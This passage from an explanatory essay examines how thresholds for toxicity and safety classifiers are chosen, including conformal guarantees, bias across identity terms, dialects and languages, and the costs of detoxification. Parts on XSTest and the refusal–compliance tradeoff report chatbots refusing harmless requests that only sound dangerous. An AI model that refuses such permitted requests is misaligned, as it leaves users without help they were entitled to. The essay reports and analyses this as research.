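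The threshold can therefore never be above 0.5, and a worse classifier gets a lower one. A classifier whose best F1 is 0.33, like Perspective's on tweets from Congress, would need a threshold of about 0.165, as if a miss were five times as bad as a false alarm. For a perfect classifier, the two errors would count equally. But the harm done by an unsafe text doesn't depend on how good the classifier is, so F1 is a poor way to choose a threshold for actual use, though it is useful for comparing classifiers.

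### Thresholds fitted to people

A more careful fit comes from Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video-SafetyBench*, a test of whether models that can watch videos give harmful answers. They asked a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B, to rate each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most toxic. Instead of using the single rating it gave, they took the probability $p(k)$ that it assigned to each rating $k$ and calculated the average

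$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p(k)$$

If the judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 2 and 40% to a rating of 4, the score is the weighted average, 2.8. This average keeps information about borderline answers that a single rating would lose.

Forty people with AI expertise then labelled 1,132 pairs of requests and answers. Each pair received at least three labels, and a majority vote decided the final one. To avoid testing the threshold on the labels they had used to choose it, Liu and colleagues split the pairs into five parts. They chose the best threshold on four parts, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test. Agreement with the human labels was highest at a threshold of 2.85, averaging 91.0%.

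| Version of the judge | Agreement | False-positive rate | Share of unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the averaged score and fitted threshold | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.7% |
| Averaged score, threshold 2.85 | 91.0% | 12.3% | 5.8% |

The two versions differ in the form of the score as well as the threshold, so fitting the threshold may account for only part of the improvement. Maximising agreement treats false alarms and misses as equally bad. The published rates imply that about half of the pairs were unsafe. With that mix, the second version has about 30 fewer false alarms per 1,000 answers, but about five more misses. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm would prefer the first version, although the miss rates are too close to be sure that they really differ.

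The labelled answers came from four models, but the researchers used the 2.85 threshold to test 24. If the false-positive rate of 12.3% held for all of them, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to do so 12.3% of the time. Yet only 7.8% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to openly harmful requests were flagged as harmful. The judge must have had a lower false-positive rate on those answers, perhaps because plain refusals are easy to recognise. The error rates measured on four models therefore don't apply to the other 20.

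Compare this with a threshold that nobody checked against people. Njeh, Nakouri and Jaafar (2025), in *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models*, built a system that rewrites a chatbot's answer if its toxicity score is above a threshold. They tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. For each one, they calculated how far rewriting lowered the scores of the flagged answers on average:

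$$\frac{\sum_i (s_i^{\text{before}} - s_i^{\text{after}})\,\mathbf{1}(s_i^{\text{before}} > \tau)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(s_i^{\text{before}} > \tau)}$$

The chosen threshold $\tau$ was the one with the largest average drop among those that led the system to rewrite no more than a set share of answers, such as half. This gave 0.58 for GPT-4 and 0.50 for Mistral.

This rule can favour thresholds that are far too high. Suppose rewriting lowers one answer's score by 0.4 and nine others' by 0.1 each. If the first answer also had the highest score, a high threshold could select it alone, giving an average drop of 0.4, compared with 0.13 if the system rewrote all ten. The rule would then favour the high threshold and leave the other nine answers unchanged, even if people considered them all harmful. The limit on rewriting doesn't prevent this, since it only rules out thresholds that are too low.

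A fall in the score also doesn't show that an answer became safer. The scoring tool measures how similar a text is to known examples of attacks and harmful behaviour, so a rewrite can improve the score just by using different words. Njeh and colleagues give "Do you think prisons have emergency exits?" as an example of a toxic query, because the answer might help someone to escape. Many people would probably disagree, and the researchers could have estimated how many by collecting a few hundred human labels. The thresholds may still help in deciding how much rewriting to do, but they aren't evidence about where harm begins.

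### A guaranteed limit on misses

A threshold that missed 8% of unsafe texts in a labelled set may miss more of the next ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method for choosing a threshold so that the expected error on the next text stays below a limit. Applied to unsafe texts that slip through, it works like this:

1. Collect $n$ texts that people judged unsafe, from the same stream in which the threshold will be used.
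2. Set the largest acceptable chance of a miss, $\alpha$.
3. Start with a high threshold and lower it step by step, counting how many of the $n$ texts still pass.
4. Stop at the first threshold where (misses + 1)/($n$ + 1) is no more than $\alpha$.

With 99 unsafe texts and a limit of 10%, the developer can accept up to nine misses, because (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) is 10%. The 1 added to the numerator counts the next unsafe text as a miss.

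This works because, when the next text is added to the other 99, at most 10 of the 100 slip through, even if the new one does. If the texts came in no special order, each was equally likely to arrive last, so the chance that the last one slips through is at most 10%. Strictly, this argument applies to the threshold that someone would choose after seeing all 100 texts. But the threshold chosen from the first 99 is at least as strict, so it can't let more through.

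The general version replaces misses with any loss $L_i(\lambda)$ that is never larger than some number $B$. Here $\lambda$ is how strict the setting is, and $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ is the average loss over the labelled texts. The method chooses the least strict setting that meets the condition

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and the expected loss on the next text is then at most $\alpha$.

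A strict limit requires a lot of labelling. With a limit of 1%, even a threshold that misses no unsafe texts meets the condition only if 1/($n$ + 1) is at most 0.01, so the developer needs at least 99 unsafe texts. If 1% of the stream is unsafe, finding that many by random sampling means labelling about 9,900 texts. With fewer than 99 unsafe texts, no threshold meets the condition, and the method uses the strictest setting, which flags everything.

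Limiting the share of unsafe texts that pass gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how common unsafe texts are. Limiting the share of all texts that are both unsafe and passed can save labour, but the guarantee may be useless. If only 1% of texts are unsafe, a threshold that flags nothing already meets a limit of 2%.

Neither limit controls false alarms. A developer can always keep misses down by flagging everything, so even a classifier that ranks texts badly can get the same guarantee as a good one. It will flag far more safe texts to do so.

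### What the guarantee needs

The argument about the last of 100 texts requires the labelled texts and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Texts sampled at random from a source that doesn't change meet this requirement. But the texts a safety filter scores often do change, because people who want harmful answers try new wordings once the old ones stop working. Coral's software also prompts commenters to rewrite flagged comments, so the second drafts it scores are a different kind of text from the first. Labelling new texts can restore the guarantee, but only until the source changes again.

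The loss must also never rise as the setting gets stricter. Misses meet this condition because lowering the threshold can't let more unsafe texts through. The share of flagged texts that are safe does not meet it, since flagging one more text can raise or lower that share. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses that can rise and fall, the method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum, $B$, whatever limit the developer sets.

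One repair is to use, at each setting, the worst loss that the text would have at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the threshold far too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares it with a second repair, which makes the same change to the average loss instead of to each text's loss. The second repair is less cautious, but its guarantee is only approximate and improves as the labelled set grows.

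*Conformal Alignment* (2024) offers a separate method for limiting the share of unsafe answers among those that pass. It can be used, for example, to select computer-written X-ray reports so that at least a chosen share of them, such as 99%, are acceptable. This method also needs exchangeable data. If 99% of a chatbot's answers are already safe, a developer could meet a 99% target by passing all of them.

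Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is an average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that the average runs over the labelled data as well as the new text. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues aimed to miss no more than 10% of the area of growths in images of the gut. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a normal distribution, about 45% of the splits went over 10%. A developer has only one labelled set and can't tell whether the threshold it gives will go over the target.

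### Limiting the worst outcomes

An average can also be low when a few answers are terrible. If people rate the answers to 90 prompts 0.02 for toxicity and the answers to 10 others 0.8, the average is less than 0.1. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead limits the average over a chosen share of answers with the worst ratings. In this example, the average for the worst tenth is 0.8. In finance, this measure is called conditional value at risk.

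The researchers start with a set of prompts and several answers to each. A classifier scores the answers, and people rate how toxic they are. For any threshold, the researchers keep the answers that the classifier scores below it and record the worst human rating for each prompt. Raising the threshold can only add answers, so this rating never falls. They then average the ratings for the worst prompts, add a margin for sampling error, and raise the threshold until the total reaches the limit.

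Once the threshold is set, the chatbot keeps writing answers to a prompt until one scores below it, then gives that answer to the user. If no answer qualifies, it can decline. Any answer below the threshold is acceptable, because the threshold was calculated on the assumption that the user would get the worst of them.

The guarantee holds even if the classifier agrees poorly with people, but the threshold is then lower, so fewer answers pass. If one answer in 20 passes for a given prompt, the chatbot has to generate 20 on average to get one it can use.

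Chen and colleagues tested this on 10,000 prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, with 40 answers to each from a small Llama 2 model. They used Detoxify's scores in place of human ratings. For the classifier, they retrained a copy of Detoxify on skewed data so that it would disagree with the original. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, 0.68 or 0.78, depending on how skewed the data was. The worst outcomes stayed within the limit, and the chatbot needed fewer attempts when the correlation was higher.

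This supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show how well the method would work with real people. To test that, people might have to rate as many as 192,000 answers, because the researchers used 6,000 of the prompts to choose the threshold and allowed up to 32 answers for each. The proof also assumes that ratings vary continuously, whereas a panel of five people voting yes or no can produce only six different averages.

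The main guarantee is that the limit holds at a confidence level the developer chooses, such as 95%, but only as the number of labelled prompts becomes large. Two older techniques that Chen and colleagues also tested work for any number of labelled prompts, but they set stricter thresholds and need more attempts per reply. All three require the prompts in use to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, and the researchers warn that the guarantee may fail if they don't.

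A limit on the overall miss rate can still leave some people unprotected. Suppose 5% of unsafe texts are in a language the classifier can't read, and it misses all of them. If it misses 5% of the other unsafe texts, the overall miss rate is 9.75%, which is within a limit of 10%.

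## Does one threshold work equally well for every group, language and kind of harm?

Suppose a classifier's scores for safe texts are normally distributed in each of two groups, with a mean of 0 in the first, 0.5 in the second, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The groups could be two dialects, or comments that mention a religion and comments that don't. A threshold of 1 wrongly flags 16% of the safe texts in the first group and 31% in the second. If the second group makes up a tenth of all safe texts, the overall false-positive rate is 17%, so a developer who looks only at that figure would hardly notice the problem.

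Raising the threshold to 2 reduces the two rates to 2.3% and 6.7%. Both groups get far fewer false alarms, but the second group's rate is now almost three times the first group's, up from about twice.

### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own researchers found a shift like this in early toxicity classifiers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) reported that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" got unreasonably high toxicity scores. They traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic, and a classifier could do well in training by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

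To measure the effect, they put 51 identity terms into template sentences such as "I am a ... person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ...". This gave 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They then compared the false-positive rate for each term, $\text{FPR}_t$, with the rate for the whole set, and added up the differences:

$$\sum_t |\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t|$$

Their remedy was to add 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms harmlessly. The total fell from 74.13 to 52.94, whereas it was 77.72 when they added as many random passages instead. A sum over 51 terms can't exceed 51, so these totals presumably cover all ten trained copies of each model, which would mean the average gap fell from about 14.5 to 10.4 percentage points. The AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed (0.960 before, 0.959 after), so the fairer classifier was about as good overall. But most of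 the gap remained, and the method helps only with terms that someone has listed.

Changing only the name in a sentence can move its score across a threshold. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" had a toxicity score of 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" had a score of 0.69, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the first.

Who suffers from such a bias depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes every comment above the threshold, people who write about being gay lose their comments. Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish those they approve, these people's comments could appear sooner than everyone else's.

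### African American English

A classifier can penalise a dialect even when the text contains no identity term. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which in African American English can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second a score of 6%.

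They also trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and compared the classifier's errors across dialects.

| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
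| Hateful or offensive tweets that it called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, even though its false-positive rate there was five times as high. This was possible because few tweets in that group were labelled anything other than "offensive". The accuracy figure implies that those few made up at most about 12% of the group, so wrongly flagging nearly half of them lowered accuracy only slightly. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that the classifier worked better on African American English.

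The labels may also be biased. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues collected new ratings of 1,351 tweets and told some raters which dialect each tweet was probably in. Without that information, raters judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. With it, the figure was 33.1%, and it was 30.1% when the instructions asked raters to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the raters were white, and some raters may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the new ratings are more accurate, some tweets that counted as correct flags in the table were false alarms.

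*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, describes another study that found the same bias in classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets. In a third study, a toxicity service rated the accounts of many American drag queens more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Hindi and German

*Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (Ghosh, Baker and colleagues, 2021) reports that Perspective gave "Motherfucker, let it go!" a toxicity score of 0.97. The score fell to 0.10 when the first word was replaced with its Hindi equivalent, which is common in Indian posts written in English. Perspective also scored "You are a Tamilian!" at 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" at 0.17. Any threshold low enough to flag the Hindi insult would also flag the harmless remark about being Tamil.

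To find such words without a ready-made list, they scored 73 million tweets from seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Mexico. They picked the words that were unusually common in each country's high-scoring tweets, then replaced "person" with each word in 33 template sentences. Words like "muslim" raised the scores of templates in the middle of the range a lot, but those of the mildest and harshest templates only slightly. Some local slurs hardly changed the scores.

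They then asked 25 people in each country to judge a selection of the words. Indian raters considered words like "muslim" no more offensive than words that barely affected the score, which supports the view that the classifier was wrong about them. Nigerian raters, however, found the corresponding group of words, which included "feminist" but also "maggot", slightly more offensive than the group the researchers had expected to contain slurs the classifier missed. A researcher from another country could easily make a classifier worse while trying to correct it.

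The bias against German was simpler and larger. Nogara and colleagues took 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and machine-translated them into English. At a threshold of 0.7, a website using Perspective would have removed ten times more German originals than translations. Across all the thresholds they tried, the median increase was about 430%.

Italian tweets scored about the same before and after translation into English, which suggests that machine translation had not made the tweets politer. When the researchers translated Italian tweets into both German and English, the German versions again scored higher. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German, although encyclopaedia entries are rarely abusive.

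They add that the bias is worst for the most toxic tweets, because the gap in scores between a tweet and its translation grew with the German score. Part of that pattern would appear even if the bias were the same for all tweets, because tweets chosen for their high German scores include many that scored too high by accident, and their translations tend to score lower. The comparison of how many tweets a website would remove doesn't have this problem.

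A small check in *From One to Many* (2024) suggests that Portuguese is affected as well as German. Of 50 hateful English sentences, 34 got a higher Perspective score after translation into Portuguese.

### Moderation services and guard models

Perspective is only one service, and some of these results are old. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 on four sets of labelled texts. Half the texts in each set were hateful or toxic. The table shows results for two of the services.

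| Test set | Perspective: safe texts flagged | Perspective: unsafe texts missed | Amazon: safe texts flagged | Amazon: unsafe texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long comments, explicit hate | 3.3% | 20.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Short posts, explicit hate | 42.3% | 20.6% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Posts by people, implicit hate | 21.8% | 55.0% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 1.2% | 75.4% | 7.2% | 51.9% |

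Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or swearing, for example through a stereotype. On the last set, Perspective almost never flagged a safe text but missed three quarters of the unsafe ones. Its AUC there was 83%, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower threshold would have caught many more unsafe ones. On the short posts, the false-positive rate was already 42%, and a lower threshold would have raised it. Some of the difference may come from the labels, since each set had its own definition of hate.

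Google's general text moderation service, which is separate from Perspective, had the worst figures for a single group. It flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people in the partly machine-written set. Only 200 of the 400 were toxic, so it flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The services also differed in which groups they handled worst. On the same set, *Lost in Moderation* measured how well each service ranked texts about one group when they were mixed with texts about all groups. Perspective did best on texts about women (90%) and worst on texts about Latin Americans (72%), while OpenAI did best on texts about disabled people (93%) and worst on texts about women (82%). Switching services can therefore change which groups are most affected by errors without spreading the errors more evenly.

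Moderation tools made for language models have many of the same problems. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested one traditional service and four designed for generative AI. They found that text related to people's identities was more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged. The reasons for the flags also followed stereotypes, with text about disability more often flagged as self-harm and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful. Raising the threshold for hate would not stop text about disability from being wrongly flagged as self-harm.

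Chatbots that decide for themselves when to refuse can be too strict about some groups and too lenient about others. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* found that models were too cautious with harmless prompts about prominent racial and religious groups, but more often failed to refuse attacks on disabled people. Airavata, a Hindi model, gave harmful answers to 8.99% of prompts about mental disability, the highest rate for any group in any model tested. The paper also warns against comparing raw refusal rates, because some groups appear more often in the toxic part of the test data and a model should refuse more prompts about them.

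*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that Llama Guard 3's results varied widely across datasets, and concluded that guard models aren't ready to detect social bias without further work. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that small classifiers trained on English and African-language examples together still did better on English.

### Harmless requests with alarming words

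Chatbots also refuse requests that only sound dangerous. XSTest, a widely used test, contains 250 of these harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). It also has 200 unsafe requests with similar wording, because otherwise a chatbot that answered everything would get a perfect score. A classifier that reacts mainly to the word "kill" will flag both kinds or pass both, wherever the developer sets the threshold.

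*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) tested moderation services, small classifiers and prompted language models on attacks, ordinary requests and requests that only seemed harmful. Some systems that were good at catching harm also often blocked harmless requests. The paper concludes that more safety inevitably makes a system less useful.

Moving the threshold on one classifier reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. *Exstill* (2026) compared several guard models on 72,229 texts in six languages. In each of four summary results, its own 4-billion-parameter guard came within one point of the F1 of the strongest rival, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B. Yet in a test of false alarms, its guard flagged 9.8% of the texts, less than half the rival's rate. An independent team should repeat the comparison, because the developer tested its own product. Still,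 the results suggest that two guards with nearly the same F1 can differ greatly in how often they flag harmless requests.

False alarms also vary with the subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured them separately for each type of risk in several fields. In one set of legal texts, a guard model called WildGuard had a false alarm rate of 0% for most types of risk but 20% for one. Microsoft's moderation service had no false alarms in the same set, but a service that never flagged anything would also have none, so this result means little without the service's recall.

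### Likelihood and severity

Different kinds of harm would need different thresholds even if the scores were perfectly accurate. The table applies the cost rule for thresholds to two kinds of harm, using invented costs.

| Possible problem | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Flag at a probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult in a comment | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A dangerous dose in medical advice | 5 | 95 | 5% |

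Blocking safe medical advice also does harm, because a patient may go without the right dose. But letting dangerous advice through could kill someone, so the threshold for blocking medical advice should still be much lower. A developer who used 50% for both kinds of harm would pass medical advice with a 40% chance of being dangerous.

Severity can also vary a lot within one category. A 10% chance of a harmful dose is much worse if the dose would cause liver failure than if it would cause a stomach ache. To take account of this, a developer needs a probability $p_k$ for each level of severity $k$ and an estimate $h_k$ of the harm at that level. The expected harm is then

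$$\sum_k p_k h_k$$

An average severity rating can't replace this sum. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer that is certainly a 3 and an answer with an even chance of being a 1 or a 5 both average 3, but the second is more dangerous if a 5 is far more than twice as bad as a 3. The averaged rating in *Video-SafetyBench* has this weakness.

According to *Lost in Moderation*, commercial services return a confidence score for each of several categories and leave the website to set thresholds and decide how to respond. These scores don't measure severity, but the website can still choose a different response for each category, such as a warning for one and removal for another.

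If crossing any one threshold is enough to flag a text, small error rates add up, as they do with the 16 questions in DICES. Hartmann and colleagues count 13 categories in OpenAI's moderation service. A false-positive rate of 1% in each could produce an overall rate of about 12%, so a developer has to check the combined rate.

### A separate threshold for each group

If one threshold produces unequal errors, a developer could set a separate one for each group. Whether this works depends on what is wrong with the scores. Suppose the unsafe texts in the first group from the start of this section have a mean score of 2. A threshold of 1 then wrongly flags 16% of that group's safe texts and misses 16% of its unsafe ones. In the second group, safe texts have a mean score of 0.5, and unsafe texts might have a mean of 2.5 or 2.

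| Mean of second group's unsafe texts | Threshold for second group | Safe texts flagged | Unsafe texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1 | 31% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 31% | 16% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 16% | 31% |

In the first two rows, all the second group's scores are half a point too high, so raising that group's threshold by half a point fixes the problem completely. In the last two rows, the classifier is worse at telling safe from unsafe texts in the second group. Raising the threshold there reduces false alarms but causes more misses, so the group needs a better classifier.

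Dixon and colleagues illustrate the fixable case with invented scores for comments about "tall", "average" and "short" people. The AUC was 0.93 within each group but only 0.79 for all comments together, because harmless comments about short people scored as more toxic than many toxic comments about the other two groups. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed measures that compare groups' whole score distributions without first choosing a threshold. These measures can help show whether the scores have shifted or the ranking is poor.

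German scores are too high in general, so a separate threshold might help. But Nogara and colleagues found that ten exact values accounted for more than a tenth of the scores of tweets from German-speaking countries. A small change in the threshold could therefore flag or pass a large batch of tweets with the same score, whatever they contained.

A separate threshold for texts that mention a group is riskier. Raising it for texts containing "gay" would let through more harmless sentences like "I am a gay man", but also more attacks on gay people, the group the change was supposed to help.

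### Calibration and equal error rates

Correcting the scores doesn't guarantee equal error rates. For example, a classifier could give every text a score of 0.2 or 0.8 and be perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 texts, so that in each group 20% of the texts scoring 0.2 and 80% of those scoring 0.8 are unsafe.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts scoring 0.2 | 900 | 500 |
| Texts scoring 0.8 | 100 | 500 |
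| Prevalence | 26% | 50% |
| Safe texts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 | 2.7% | 20% |
| Unsafe texts missed | 69% | 20% |

The scores mean the same thing in both groups, but a safe text is seven times as likely to be flagged in group B as in the other group. This is because group B has more texts that look unsafe, and a fifth of those are safe.

A short calculation shows that this isn't peculiar to the example. In a group with prevalence $\pi$, let $m_0$ be the average score of safe texts and $m_1$ that of unsafe ones. With calibrated scores, the average score of all texts equals the prevalence:

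$$\pi = \pi m_1 + (1-\pi)m_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m_0}{1-m_1} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

If two groups had equal error rates at every threshold, they would also have the same $m_0$ and $m_1$. The left side would then be the same for both, which is impossible if their prevalence differs. The only exception is a perfect classifier, which gives every safe text 0 and every unsafe text 1. The groups can still have equal error rates at one threshold, but a flagged text would then be more likely to be unsafe in the group with the higher prevalence.

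A developer who wants equal false-positive rates here has to treat equally risky texts differently, for example by passing some texts from group B that score 0.8 and flagging all of those from group A. Many people would object that this judges writers by their group. It also requires knowing each writer's group, and collecting that information can endanger the people it describes. But with a single threshold, safe writers in group B are wrongly flagged more often because of what other members of their group wrote, which also judges them by their group.

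This objection is much weaker against separate thresholds that only correct the scores. If German tweets scoring 0.7 are toxic as often as English tweets scoring 0.3, a threshold of 0.7 for German and 0.3 for English treats equal risks equally, unlike a threshold of 0.7 for both. A developer can make that correction first and then decide whether the remaining gap justifies treating equal risks differently.

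Both steps need human labels for every group, and the experiment on African American English showed that these labels may carry the same bias as the scores. Collecting them also takes a lot of work. With 100 safe texts from a group, a false-positive rate of 16% has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Getting even that precision for each of Dixon and colleagues' 51 identity terms in all 18 languages that Perspective covers would take 91,800 safe texts.

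## What happens when models are filtered or trained against the score?

Most of the error rates so far come from texts that nobody had selected by score. But developers filter and train models with these scores, which changes what the models write. A threshold that matched human judgements of a model's old output can fail to match them on its new output.

### A thousand texts before and after

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 100 of a model's 1,000 texts, and people consider 80 of those toxic. The classifier also misses 20 toxic texts. The developer then trains the model to get lower scores. Afterwards, the model writes harmless texts that the classifier passes in place of nine tenths of the toxic texts that the classifier can recognise, and nothing else changes.

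| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 80 | 8 |
| Toxic but passed | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless but flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless and passed | 880 | 952 |
| Precision | 80% | 29% |
| Recall | 80% | 29% |
| Raw agreement with people | 96% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.27 |

Training reduced the number of toxic texts from 100 to 28. The number of flagged texts fell by the same amount, so the classifier still gives the right rate. But most of its flags are now wrong, and it misses most of the remaining toxic texts. Precision would have fallen with any classifier, because toxic texts became rarer. Recall fell because the training removed only the kind of toxic text that the classifier can recognise.

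A second round of training would do much less good. The classifier now flags 28 of the model's 1,000 texts, but only 8 of those are toxic, so most of any further improvement in the score has to come from avoiding the 20 harmless ones. A model that stopped writing all 28 would get a perfect score, but 20 of its 1,000 texts would still be toxic because the classifier misses them.

### Training filters at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05

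Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models at DeepMind (*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, 2021). They started with a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then scored every page with Perspective and trained new models only on pages that scored no higher than 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These filters kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the pages, respectively.

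The thresholds are far below those websites use for moderation. Only 0.6% of the pages scored 0.5 or higher, so over 99% of the pages the strictest filter removed scored below 0.5.

They also tried two methods that leave the training text unchanged. An output filter had the model write up to four continuations of a prompt, stopping at the first that scored below 0.01 on a separate classifier. If none did, it kept the lowest-scoring one. The other method, PPLM, steered the model away from toxic text by adjusting its internal activity as it wrote.

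The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective, using prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompt | Toxic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Training text filtered at 0.2 | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Training text filtered at 0.1 | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Standard, with output filter | 1% | 5% | 31% |
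| Filtered at 0.05, with output filter | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| All three methods | 0% | 1% | 8% |

The output filter alone beat the strictest training filter in every comparison, without discarding any training text. With all the methods combined, Perspective detected almost no toxicity.

Welbl and colleagues then had at least three people judge whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. They used 300 continuations for each model, taking extra ones from the high end of the scale, and weighted the results to correct for this. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the standard model and 0.48 overall, so the raters often disagreed with each other as well as with the score.

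On average, the human ratings and the Perspective scores fell together, so the methods did make the models less toxic. But a high score no longer reliably indicated toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that, among continuations scoring above 0.75, the average score stayed at about 0.85 as the methods got stronger, while the average human rating fell to nearly zero. Most of these texts were false positives, including tasting notes for a beer that scored 0.90 and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons that scored 0.95. The finding is least certain for the model that combined all three methods, because only three of its texts scored above 0.75.

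Identity terms were especially common among the flagged texts. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the standard model's flagged continuations (those scoring above 0.5), and in 30.2% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. For "muslim", the share rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The share for "gay" could have risen this much without the filtered model writing the word more often, if the number of flagged texts containing it had stayed the same and the number of other flagged texts had fallen by 90%.

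Some of these flags were correct. One of the researchers read 50 random continuations as a rough check and considered 32% clearly harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

### What the filters cost

The strictest training filter made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each actual next token (a word or part of a word), rose from 2.37 to 2.66, about the same as for an unfiltered model a third of the size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters hardly noticed any difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the writing was, so a developer who only read samples could easily miss the damage.

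Some of the decline in ability was intended, since a model that predicts abuse badly is less likely to write it. Loss rose by 34% on pages that scored 0.5 or higher, compared with 7% on pages below 0.1. But it also rose more on harmless text about some groups than about others. The standard model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about actors and actresses, whereas the filtered models did worse on those about actresses. Among the four American ethnic groups tested, loss rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans. It also rose more on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, and had already been higher on the former.

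*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found the same problem with other methods. It tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which also rises as predictions get worse. With PPLM, one of the four methods, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

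Stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects. GPT-2's perplexity was originally about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. Xu and colleagues then applied GeDi, a method that combines the model's predictions with those of a second model trained on non-toxic text. As they increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose steadily, approaching 400 at an extreme setting.

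They also had crowdworkers compare continuations from the treated models with those from ordinary GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the treated models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. The crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often on these prompts as on prompts in White-aligned English. A chatbot with this fault would push some users to rewrite their questions in another dialect to get a sensible answer.

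Xu and colleagues blame the labels on Jigsaw's comments, from which all four methods learned what to avoid. Raters had too often marked African American English and mentions of minorities as toxic, so filtering based on those labels teaches the model to avoid the dialect as well as the abuse.

The score can also exaggerate the toxicity of a model's responses to a dialect. After the strictest training filter, Welbl and colleagues' model produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters put the average toxicity at 2% and 4% respectively, with standard errors of 3 and 4 percentage points, so their ratings don't show a clear difference between the dialects.

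### Bias that the loss can't show

The output filter seemed to cost almost nothing by comparison, but Welbl and colleagues explain why the loss can hide its bias. Suppose the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least $\varepsilon$ and has the model try again whenever it rejects one. Filtering can then reduce the probability of any particular text by a factor of $\varepsilon$ at most. The logarithm of that factor is spread over all $n$ tokens in the text, so the loss per token rises by no more than

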